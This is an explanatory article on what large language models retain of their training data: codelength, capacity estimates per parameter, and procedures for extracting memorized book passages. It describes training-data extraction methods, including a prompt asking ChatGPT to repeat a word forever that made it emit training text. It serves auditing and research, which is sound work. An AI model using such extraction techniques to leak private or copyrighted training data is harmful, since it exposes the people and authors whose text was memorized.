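# What a large language model retains of its training data and its context, and how to test it

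## What it means for a model to retain something

A large language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The finished model is a file of numbers far smaller than that text, so it cannot hold most of the text. It does hold some, in some form, because models have reproduced newspaper articles and long stretches of books almost word for word. People disagree about how to describe this, partly because they use "memorized" to mean several different things.

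Retention, the broadest term, covers any information about a specific training text or prompt that someone can recover from the model by any method. Memorization is retention of a specific training text in the model's weights, beyond what general knowledge of language would predict. That general knowledge, which the model has learned about the kind of text it saw rather than about any one example, is called generalization.

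### Tokens, probabilities and bits

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Its parameters, or weights, determine how it computes these probabilities. They are the strengths of the connections in a neural network, and there are often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" first after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, *The Files are in the Computer*, 2024). To write text, a separate sampling procedure picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

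The same probabilities measure how well a model predicts a text that already exists. An event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. Adding up the costs along the text gives its codelength:

codelength(x) = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) = −log₂ p(x)

If two people have the same model, this is, up to rounding, the number of bits one would have to send the other so that the other could rebuild the text exactly. Suppose the sentence "Snow fell on Tuesday." appears in the middle of a local news report, and two models score it with the preceding lines as context. Model A never saw the report. Model B was trained the same way, except that its data included the report many times. The probabilities in this example are invented.

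| Token | Model A | Bits | Model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 |
| fell | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| on | 1/4 | 2 | nearly 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 | nearly 1 | 0 |
| Whole sentence | about 1 in a million | 20 | 1/16 | 4 |

A program with no knowledge of language, which assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 65,536, would need 16 bits per token, or 80 for the sentence. Model A needs 20. The 60-bit reduction comes from generalization, since Model A has learned grammar and the usual patterns of weather reports. Model B needs 16 fewer bits than Model A because it trained on this particular page, and those 16 bits are the memorization. In a real audit, nobody has a Model A whose training data differs from that of the model under test by exactly one page, and much of the work is finding a substitute.

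### What comes from training and what comes from the prompt

A running model can hold information about a text in two places, its weights and its activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends and are the same for every user. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input, and they last only as long as the program keeps them. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, stores some of them for reuse. It keeps a set of vectors for each earlier token in the key-value cache and uses them when it produces the next token. A model's context is the text it receives at the time of use, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any document or web page that the surrounding software has added.

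It is easy to mistake copying from the context for recall from the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat after them the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and it did. They then did the same with a parody they had written about spice and the recipes of a "Starlight Diner", which almost certainly appears in no training set, and ChatGPT repeated it equally well. The monologue may well be in the weights, but this test doesn't establish that, because copying from the context explains both results. In terms of codelength, any text takes few bits to encode once it is in the context.

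An argument by the economist Tyler Cowen runs into the same point. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging among other things that OpenAI's models had memorized its articles. Cowen replied that one could equally well find the day's lead article on a toothpick, given sufficiently exact instructions for measuring it and translating the result. True enough, but then the instructions contain the article. As Cooper and Grimmelmann answer, ChatGPT went on with text that was in the article and not in the prompt, so the information came from the model. (An auditor would want to rule out web search first. A chatbot that has just fetched an article can quote it from the context.)

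### Records with gaps

There are many degrees between keeping a text whole and losing it, since a record can hold some details and lack others. Cognitive scientists have argued about such records for decades. The Bowdoin College course notes *Mircocognition* summarise the 007 principle from the philosopher Andy Clark's book *Microcognition*: an organism will store and process only as much information as it needs to get the job done. The name alludes to the spy's need-to-know rule.

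Some of the best-known evidence concerns vision. *Where Brain, Body and World Collide* (Clark, 1998) describes experiments in which people looked at a picture on a screen while the experimenters changed parts of it that the viewers were not attending to. They made each change during a saccade, a quick jump of the eye. A tree turned into a shrub, a car appeared, or a hat vanished. Viewers mostly noticed nothing unless the experimenters had told them beforehand which feature to watch. Psychologists call this change blindness. Clark finds it a compelling hypothesis that the visual system never tries to build a detailed inner picture, and instead looks again whenever a task requires a detail. He compares it to a shop that seems to stock everything because its computers reorder each item just before a customer wants it.

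He also describes Herbert, a robot that collected soft-drink cans in a crowded laboratory. Herbert had a ring of ultrasonic sensors to avoid collisions, a crude detector for table-like outlines, and a laser that swept the table for can-like ones. It built no detailed map of the room and did no conventional planning. Herbert is arguably better evidence than the human experiments that a sparse record can be enough, because its builders knew what it stored. The experimenters had to infer what human viewers stored from what the viewers failed to say.

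That inference is not secure. To report a change, a viewer must have taken in the old scene, kept it, and compared it with the new one, and when a viewer misses a change, an observer can't tell which step failed. Later experiments found that people who miss a change often hold a representation of some aspects of the earlier scene. Simons and Rensink were among the first to draw the inference, but in *Change Blindness, Representations, and Consciousness* (2005) they call their earlier claim that change blindness supports sparse representations overly strong. They still find the sparse view appealing, but argue that change blindness reveals a lot about how people can use visual representations and little about how much those representations contain.

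Clark's principle and the objection to its evidence both apply to language models. A model that fails to complete a passage may still hold a good deal of information about it. The principle gives a reason to expect gaps in what a model retains, but doesn't guarantee them. Clark argues that a detailed inner model requires computation that an animal or robot can avoid by looking again. Training, however, penalises bad predictions and puts little or no penalty on storage itself, so useless detail can survive wherever the parameters have room for it. The context is perhaps a closer parallel to the visual scene than the training data is, since a transformer can look up earlier tokens in its key-value cache and has less need to carry a full summary forward.

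We call a record sparse when it is missing details. In papers on neural networks, "sparse" usually means that few neurons are active at a time. The record of a news report could be spread across thousands of active neurons and still be sparse in our sense because it lacks the date.

### Copies, compression or patterns

A model is too small to store a copy of everything in its training set. If it did store copies, like a folder of files, it could return any training text whole on the right request, and every training text would have a codelength near zero. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes by training its image generator, Stable Diffusion. That leaves one or two bytes per image, far too little to store a photograph. Yet Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues at Google DeepMind recovered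 one specific training photograph, slightly grainy and slightly shifted, by giving Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz". Some images must therefore have taken up far more than their share of the file, while most had hardly any space of their own.

Unlike a folder, a model also has no index. Each parameter can contribute to many outputs, and nobody can in general identify which parameters encode a given page. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that this doesn't bear on whether the page is in the model, since the bytes of an image file don't look like the picture when printed out either.

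The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" in the *New Yorker* in February 2023. JPEG is a lossy image format, which permanently discards the detail that a viewer is least likely to miss. If this description is right, a test should recover the gist of any training text but not its exact wording. Training texts would take somewhat fewer bits to encode than unseen ones, but none would take close to zero.

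The Times's exhibits do not fit that. In one, GPT-4 was given the start of an article about New York taxi medallions and continued it for hundreds of words. It dropped "signature" from "signature yellow cabs", wrote "medallions" where the article had "cabs", and left out a sentence on Mayor de Blasio and a paragraph on the $855 million the city had made. Nearly everything else matched. Cooper and Grimmelmann keep Chiang's picture but make the blur uneven, with most of the training data heavily blurred and a few parts almost perfectly sharp. This fits both the taxi article and the arithmetic about image sizes. Their version does not help predict which texts are sharp, so an auditor still has to test the text in question.

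*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply to Chiang on the blog *Computational Complexity*, objects that this is the wrong kind of compression. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. On this view, training removes the randomness, much as a juice factory removes the water, and generation adds fresh randomness to get back some version of the original. If so, a test should find fluent text of the right sort with different particulars, and a training text should take no fewer bits to encode than an equally ordinary text that the model never saw. This is a fair account of generalization and of the 60 bits in the snow example, but it doesn't explain the other 16.

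AI companies in copyright suits often say that a model contains only statistical patterns. If "patterns" means regularities that many texts share, a test should find no difference between a training text and a matched control, meaning an unseen text of similar source, style and length. But a pattern can also be specific to one text. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that "regarded" following "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* is also a pattern, and a model that has learned enough patterns of that kind has the whole book. No test result can contradict the companies' description until someone specifies how particular a pattern may be.

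### Memorization, regurgitation, extraction and membership

The terms that most need to be kept distinct are memorization, regurgitation and extraction, which Cooper and Grimmelmann define. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece, by any method, including those not yet invented. Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) opens by quoting these definitions.

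Memorization is thus a property the model acquires in training, while regurgitation and extraction happen when it runs. Regurgitation implies memorization, but not vice versa. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which has scanned whole books but permanently withholds one snippet on every page and one full page in ten from its search previews. The withheld text is still in the database, though no reader will ever see it in a preview. Similarly, a filter that blocks a chatbot from printing an article does not change the model's weights.

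Failure to extract a text is also weak evidence because a different prompt or another try might succeed. In late 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it usually broke off and produced other text, some of which was training data, including a biography of the novelist Holly Black that was unrelated to the prompt. The model had held that text all along, and the researchers' new method brought it out. Chance matters too, because the sampling procedure usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Model B would produce the snow sentence in about one run out of 16, so a tester who tried once would probably miss it, while one who tried 16 times would have about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

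Cooper and Grimmelmann's threshold, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion, suits copyright law but is too high for some audits. Five tokens about snow are too few to be a substantial portion, but the 16 bits are still information about one specific page, so they count as memorization in the wider sense given at the start.

Membership, by contrast, is a fact about the training data. A text is a member if it was in the data and a non-member if it was not. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a text is a member, without needing the model to output it. A member may leave no detectable trace in the model. A model can also produce recognisable output that is not a copy of any member. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, for example, produced pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, a scene that presumably no training image showed. If a book is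 absent from the training data but reviews that quote it are present, the model can memorize the quoted passages without being trained on the book itself.

### What an auditor may want to know

An auditor who asks whether a model "contains" some text could mean any of several things, and each needs its own kind of test.

- How much can the model hold in total? Here one needs training data whose information content is known in advance, and the answer is a limit for the model as a whole. It leaves open whether any particular book is inside.
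- Has it kept this text? The auditor tries to get the text out, or compares its codelength with those of matched controls. If neither shows anything, membership inference may still pick up a trace.
- Where is it? Prompting alone won't settle this. Someone has to open the model up and read or alter its activations and weights.
- Does the model need it? A detail can be present and idle, so the test is to remove or change the detail and see whether the behaviour changes.
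- Is it gone? This is the hardest to answer with a yes, for the reason that Simons and Rensink ran into with their viewers: silence has more than one cause. Cooper and Grimmelmann know of no method that guarantees that a model has not memorized data it was trained on. An auditor can only try several methods of recovery and report which ones failed.

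## Estimating how much a model can store

An audit can start by estimating the model's capacity, which is the most information about its training set that it can store. This estimate rules out some claims before anyone tests a particular text. Capacity is hard to measure with ordinary text because both memorization and generalization shorten the text's codelength. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on text with nothing to generalize from.

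### Filling a model with random strings

Their text consisted of random tokens. A program draws each token independently from a vocabulary of V tokens, all equally likely, so practice on other strings doesn't help to predict the next token. Each token carries log₂ V bits, and a dataset of N strings of S tokens carries

H = N × S × log₂ V

bits. Morris and colleagues used V = 2,048 and S = 64, which gives 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. A model that has never seen a given string needs at least 704 bits, on average, to encode it. If a trained model encodes a training string in 100 bits, the other 604 must come from its weights.

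The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate N random strings and compute H.
2. Train a new model on them until their codelength has nearly stopped falling.
3. Add up the codelengths of all the strings under the trained model and subtract the sum from H. The difference is the number of memorized bits.
4. Repeat with larger datasets and take the highest result as the capacity.

Step 4 matters because a model can't store more than its data contain. Suppose a tester runs the procedure on a model with 1 million parameters and gets the following results (invented numbers, in millions of bits).

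| Strings | Bits in the data | Codelength after training | Memorized bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.41 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| 4,000 | 2.82 | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| 8,000 | 5.63 | 2.05 | 3.58 |
| 16,000 | 11.26 | 7.67 | 3.59 |

The model memorizes 2,000 or 4,000 strings almost completely, so those measurements reflect only the size of the dataset. With 8,000 strings it reaches its capacity, and doubling the data again barely increases the amount it memorizes. That capacity is about 3.6 million bits, or 3.6 bits per parameter.

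Morris and colleagues found much the same in real models. They built transformers based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The number of bits a model memorized levelled off as the dataset grew, and this maximum rose in proportion to the parameter count, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the bits per weight increased what the model stored by only about 9%.

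Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement with the same V and S on a model of 2.2 million parameters that they had first trained on Wikipedia articles. The model had stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, so stopping at 16,000 steps would have underestimated its capacity by about a quarter. Tan and colleagues also checked for false positives by scoring 1,024 random strings that the model had never seen. In every run, they found less than 0.25 memorized bits per string, compared with 704 for a fully memorized string.

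All of these figures are lower bounds. They measure how much a model stored when trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps and isn't guaranteed to find the best ones. A model trained another way might store more.

### Ordinary text and the reference model

For a news report or a novel, nobody knows H. Morris and colleagues replace it with the codelength under a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language in the way that Model A did for the snow report. The memorized bits of a text x are then

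m(x) = max(0, codelength of x under the reference − codelength of x under the tested model).

The zero applies to texts that the tested model predicts worse than the reference does, which count as showing no memorization. *How much can language models memorize?* calls this quantity unintended memorization, and the 2026 conference version contrasts it with what a model has learned about the process that generated the data.

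The result depends on the choice of reference. Morris and colleagues used both a model of the same size as the tested one, trained on the whole dataset, and an "oracle", meaning whichever model predicted the evaluation text best, even if it was much larger. A weak reference makes memorization look larger than it is, because the formula also counts the tested model's better general prediction of the language as memorization. A strong reference can hide memorization. Suppose a small model would need 25 bits for a sentence it wasn't trained on, and needs 18 after training on the page. The 7-bit difference is memorization. If a large oracle also needs 18 bits, because it is better at predicting weather reports in general, the formula gives zero. A reference trained on the same page can hide memorization too, since it may also have memorized the sentence.

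When a model trains on real text, the number of bits it memorizes grows with the dataset until the data hold more information than the model can store. Beyond that point, it memorizes less of the individual texts and gets better at predicting text it has never seen. This is a case of double descent, a pattern researchers had already described in many neural networks, in which the error on unseen examples falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model or its dataset grows. Morris and colleagues found that the second fall begins at about the point where the information in the dataset exceeds the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that can't store its examples separately saves space by storing what they have in common, which also helps it predict new examples.

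This is plausible, but a model doesn't have to be full before it generalizes. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, a kind of arithmetic in which results wrap around like hours on a clock. The models trained on half of all possible problems and were tested on the other half. For the prime 107, Song and Ye's capacity estimate implies that about 49,000 parameters are enough to memorize every training answer. Yet at about 137,000 parameters, some training runs reached high accuracy on the unseen problems as soon as they did on the training ones. Song and Ye argue that a model learns the general rule when it can do so sooner than it can memorize the answers, even if it has room to store them.

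### Why other experiments give other figures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts rather than tokens, which Morris and colleagues had counted. They wrote biographies of invented people, in sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Each person has a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun, which together carry 47.6 bits. The names are chosen from 160 million possible ones, which adds about 10.6 bits per person in a set of 100,000 people. The whole set therefore holds about 5.8 million bits.

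To measure how many of those bits a model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li add up its codelength over only the tokens that state the facts, leaving out phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from". The best models, at sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. By their rule of thumb, a model with about 3.2 million parameters could learn the 100,000 biographies almost perfectly. Storing 2 bits per parameter required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per parameter.

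Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 probably comes from what the count leaves out. A model trained on biographies also has to learn to write the sentences and to recognise a fact in different wordings, which takes up parameters without adding to the total. After some further training, the models could use the facts they had stored to answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" So a model can keep someone's birth date without keeping any of the sentences that gave it, which is an incomplete record of the kind described earlier.

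Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the weights of trained models to save space, as developers often do before releasing them. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce the models' storage capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An auditor should test the version in use, because a heavily compressed copy may have lost facts that the original still holds.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether storage grows in proportion to parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers on random facts written as triples, like (Paris, capital_of, France). They showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times, tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and searched for the narrowest one-layer model that recalled every fact. The width it needed grew only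 with the logarithm of the number of facts, which would mean that a slightly wider model can hold far more facts.

That result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary. In these experiments every new person or place is a new token, so the table grows with the data. The largest dataset has 49,920 facts, which carry about 700,000 bits, and the table makes up 99% of that model's parameters. The other 4,617 parameters could hold at most about 148,000 bits, even at 32 bits each, so most of the information has to be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. This is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. Basareh and colleagues' criticism of earlier training methods is stronger. If a researcher fixes the number of training steps and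 the number of examples per step, each example gets fewer exposures as the dataset grows, so the estimates for the largest datasets may be too low.

The lowest figure comes from Song and Ye, who needed a capacity estimate for their arithmetic experiments. They trained models of roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters to give a random label for each random four-token input, and found that the models stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their training settings discouraged memorization. Dropout switched off a random fifth of the activations in part of the network at each step, strong weight decay pulled the weights towards zero, and training stopped early once progress stalled. They describe this figure as achieved storage and don't claim it is an upper limit.

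How much a parameter stores also depends on where it is in the model. Tan and colleagues were mainly interested in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a frozen model and often share as separate files. On their 2.2-million-parameter model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Adapters in the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while adapters of nearly the same size in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, stored 2.03.

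| Work | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 (16-bit weights), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, training all weights | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, training only an adapter | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, with perfect recall | 2.04 to 2.19 on the larger datasets |
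| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

These experiments measure how much models stored after training, but in theory a model could store more. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize labels for N sequences, as long as the tokens in them are sufficiently distinct. But a million random yes-or-no labels carry a million bits, so a thousand parameters would need to hold about a thousand bits each, and ordinary weights have only 16 or 32. The proof still suggests that the measured 3.6 bits per parameter isn't built into the transformer design, and the only firm limit on storage is the size of the model file.

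The number of parameters in many commercial models is unknown. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates it from how many unrelated facts a model knows. If a parameter can hold only a few bits, a model that knows many such facts must have many parameters. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and calibrated the scores on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. For a closed model, the size estimate could be off by about a factor of three in either direction. The method also underestimates the size of a model that refuses to answer questions it could have answered. The questions cover only a small fraction of what a model knows, so they don't give a new figure for bits per parameter. However, the size estimate can be used to work out roughly how much a model can store when its developer publishes nothing about its size.

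### A budget for one novel

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Spread evenly over the training data, this comes to 28.8 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.002 bits per token. A novel of 100,000 tokens would get about 190 bits, enough for 24 characters of plain text.

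Suppose that a model with a good general knowledge of English, but none of this book, needs 3 bits per token to encode the novel. Storing the exact wording of the whole novel then takes about 300,000 bits. At the same number of bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold 252 billion bits, so the novel would use roughly a millionth of its capacity. It would use about one part in 100,000 of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. A model can't keep the average text, but it has plenty of room for a particular one, which is how some models can hold whole books almost word for word. If models retain so little of the average text, membership inference should be hard too, as a scaling law that Morris and colleagues fitted predicts.

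The budget rests on several assumptions:

- Storage per parameter is the same in large models as in small ones. The largest model that Morris and colleagues filled with random strings had about 20 million parameters, so the calculation extrapolates by a factor of 400 for the smaller model here and 3,500 for the larger. Allen-Zhu and Li went up to 500 million parameters, which is still 140 times smaller than the larger one.
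- The whole capacity is available for exact wording. In fact a model also has to store grammar, facts and skills.
- The novel costs 3 bits per token. The true figure depends on the book and on the model, and a book full of stock phrases would cost less.
- Training lasts long enough to fill the model. Song and Ye found that memorizing data that would take up a tenth of their models' capacity took around 37 passes, by their fitted curve, and half the capacity took around 3,100. Developers of large models can rarely afford many passes over their data.

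Neither conclusion depends much on the constant. If each of the 8 billion parameters is a 16-bit number, the file can't hold more than 128 billion bits, however well the model is trained. That is still less than 0.01 bits per token. If the 70-billion-parameter model stored only a hundredth of the assumed amount, it would still have room for about 8,400 novels. An auditor can rely on the budget for these two points, but should not use it to calculate how many books a particular model contains.

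Developers of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, may give both a total and an "active" parameter count. The total is the better guide to capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models with the same total, although they used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Li's factual scores also followed the total count more closely than the active one.

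The same arithmetic applies to adapters. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and can hold about 80 million bits. An adapter that its owner might consider a minor change to the base model could therefore store more than 260 novels, at 300,000 bits per novel.

### Which texts get the space

Repetition has the clearest effect on how much is stored. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers among an adapter's training examples, trained it for three passes over the data, and measured how many of each identifier's 26.4 bits it had stored. On average, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared 4 times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

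Repeated tries would recover some of these identifiers but not others. After 16 appearances, about 2.6 bits are missing, so a model that has stored the average amount would produce the right identifier in about one try out of six. After a single appearance, 21.9 bits are missing, and the chance is about one in 4 million. No realistic number of tries would recover that identifier, even though the adapter has retained 4.5 bits of information about it.

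Counting exact copies of a text usually understates its exposure, because reprints and quotations repeat the wording, and reviews and summaries repeat the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that one pass through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, might present the capital of the United States a million times. The training method can also change the effect of repetition. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The adapter stored none of the planted identifiers, because the model never happened to produce one and so was never rewarded for it.

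How much a model retains of one text depends on what else is in the training data, because all the texts share the model's limited capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact had 100 exposures, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures it fell by a factor of only 1.3, so the loss was greatest for texts of middling frequency. Putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. Allen-Zhu and Li think a web address at the start of a page could have the same effect. If they are right, the source of a text can affect how well a model retains it, regardless of the text's content.

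Rarity can make memorization easier or harder, depending on what is rare. A text or fact that seldom appears in the training data is hard to memorize. *Memory Dial* (2026), which compares models trained with weaker and stronger pressure to memorize, reports that frequent sequences are easier to memorize than rare ones. Li describes a rough frequency cutoff, lower for larger models, above which a model knows most facts and below which it knows few. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers have 10 to 50 citations. Near the cutoff, a model's knowledge has gaps. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o knew that a Chinese hacking contest called Hackergame existed but made up the names of its challenges.

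A model has more to memorize when a text's wording is unusual. A sentence full of stock phrases already takes few bits to encode, so there is little to memorize. One with rare names or words takes many, and each exposure changes the weights more to fit it. In the text experiments of Morris and colleagues, the most strongly memorized sequences tended to contain rare words, often from languages other than English. The text most likely to take up a lot of space therefore has distinctive wording and appears many times in the training data, such as a famous novel or a licence notice that thousands of websites copy.

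Larger models also need fewer repetitions. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on random binary sequences, which knowledge of language cannot help them memorize. Larger transformers could memorize more and did so faster, and large ones could memorize a sequence after seeing it once. Even if a threshold such as "fewer than ten copies is safe" held for one model, it would not carry over to a bigger one.

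In the same experiments, practice at memorizing random sequences reduced the number of presentations a model needed to memorize a new one, so material that comes late in training may be easier to memorize than material that comes early. The model also has less time to forget late material. Li cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models lose some of their facts over successive stages of fine-tuning. Both findings suggest that a model retains recent training text better, but random binary sequences are very different from natural text, and fine-tuning differs from the main training run. A direct test of the effect of order would place the same text early in one training run and late in another, then compare its codelength at the end of each run.

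## Measuring whether a model can reproduce a particular text

To test whether a model can reproduce a particular text, an auditor gives it part of the text and measures how likely it is to continue with the part that follows. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. A capacity estimate can't replace this test, because it can show that a model has room for a novel but not whether the model has stored one. The test is easiest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the auditor can read the probability the model gives to every token.

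### The procedure

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, worked through whole books this way. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Obtain the text. They used the copies in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by file-sharing and that Meta used to train its Llama models.
2. Take a passage of 100 tokens and cut it in half. The first 50 tokens are the prefix, which goes into the prompt. The other 50, about 38 words, are the suffix.
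3. Choose a decoding rule, which is the way software picks each token from the model's probabilities.
4. Score the suffix, either with a yes or no or with a probability, and count it as extracted if it passes a threshold.
5. Slide the window. Move the starting point forward by 10 characters and repeat, until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping passages.
6. Compute coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

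Step 5 uses overlapping passages because outsiders rarely know where the developer's software cut the book into training sequences, and a model that fails to reproduce a passage from one starting point may succeed from another a few characters later. Coverage counts each character once, even where extracted suffixes overlap. If a text of 2,000 characters has two extracted suffixes, at characters 401 to 600 and 501 to 700, together they cover 300 characters, so coverage is 15%.

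The edition also affects the score. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has memorized *1984* but not the editor's foreword in the Books3 copy, so including the foreword would lower the score. A copyright notice raises the score because thousands of books print the same words. It is best to remove both, or at least to score them separately.

The length of the prefix can change the result substantially. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. More context makes it easier for the model to continue a passage it has memorized, but it doesn't make everything extractable. The same model has mostly memorized Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but a stretch of about 45,000 characters could not be extracted at any prefix length tested.

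### Greedy decoding and exact probabilities

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the output is the same every time and the test gives a yes or no for each passage. Developers usually report this test when they release a model, but their users mostly get sampled text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that greedy decoding can underestimate what those users might see. The paper instead measures how likely the suffix is to appear at least once in n attempts.

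Answering this doesn't require any sampling. The auditor runs the model once over the whole passage, reads off the probability of each actual token given the ones before it, and multiplies the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens:

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

The suffix's codelength, given the prefix, is −log₂ p.

Suppose that every suffix token has a probability of 0.9. Then p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is 7.6 bits. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this has to fall to 0.05, so

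n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 580.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula for any target chance. If each token in a 100-token suffix has a probability of 0.9, the whole suffix has a probability of only 1 in 38,000, so results for suffixes of different lengths aren't comparable.

Greedy decoding would produce the 50-token suffix, since a token with probability 0.9 must be the most probable. These invented passages show that the two methods can disagree in either direction.

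| Probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens | Greedy decoding | Probability of the suffix | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | Succeeds | 0.5% | 580 |
| Nearly 1, except for one token at 0.45 whose rival has 0.55 | Fails | 45% | 6 |
| 0.6 each | Succeeds | 8 in a trillion | About 370 billion |

In the second row, the book might have "grey" where the model gives "gray" a slightly higher probability. Greedy decoding would then never reproduce the passage, though almost half of all sampled attempts would. In the third row, greedy decoding reproduces the passage, but a user who samples would never see it. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, so a report should include the decoding rule along with the result.

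Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. That threshold is about 10 bits for the whole suffix. It is strict, because at the 3 bits per token assumed earlier for an unmemorized novel, the same suffix would take 150 bits. In the novels they tested from after the models were trained, nothing except boilerplate and famous quotations came near the threshold. They also restrict sampling to the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescale those probabilities to add up to 1, a common setting called top-k. If even one of the book's tokens is not among the 40 at its step, the suffix's probability is exactly zero, and no number of attempts will produce it.

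### Allowing a few tokens to differ

Exact matching is too strict for many purposes. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gives the exact suffix a probability of 14.3%. It gives the greedy continuation, which is slightly different, 14.8%, and another near-copy 6.7%. A reader would take any of the three for Fitzgerald's text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all suffixes within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

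With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing just one or two of the 50 tokens gives more than a trillion variants, too many to check individually. Sampling avoids checking them all but still takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% needs about 100,000 samples per passage.

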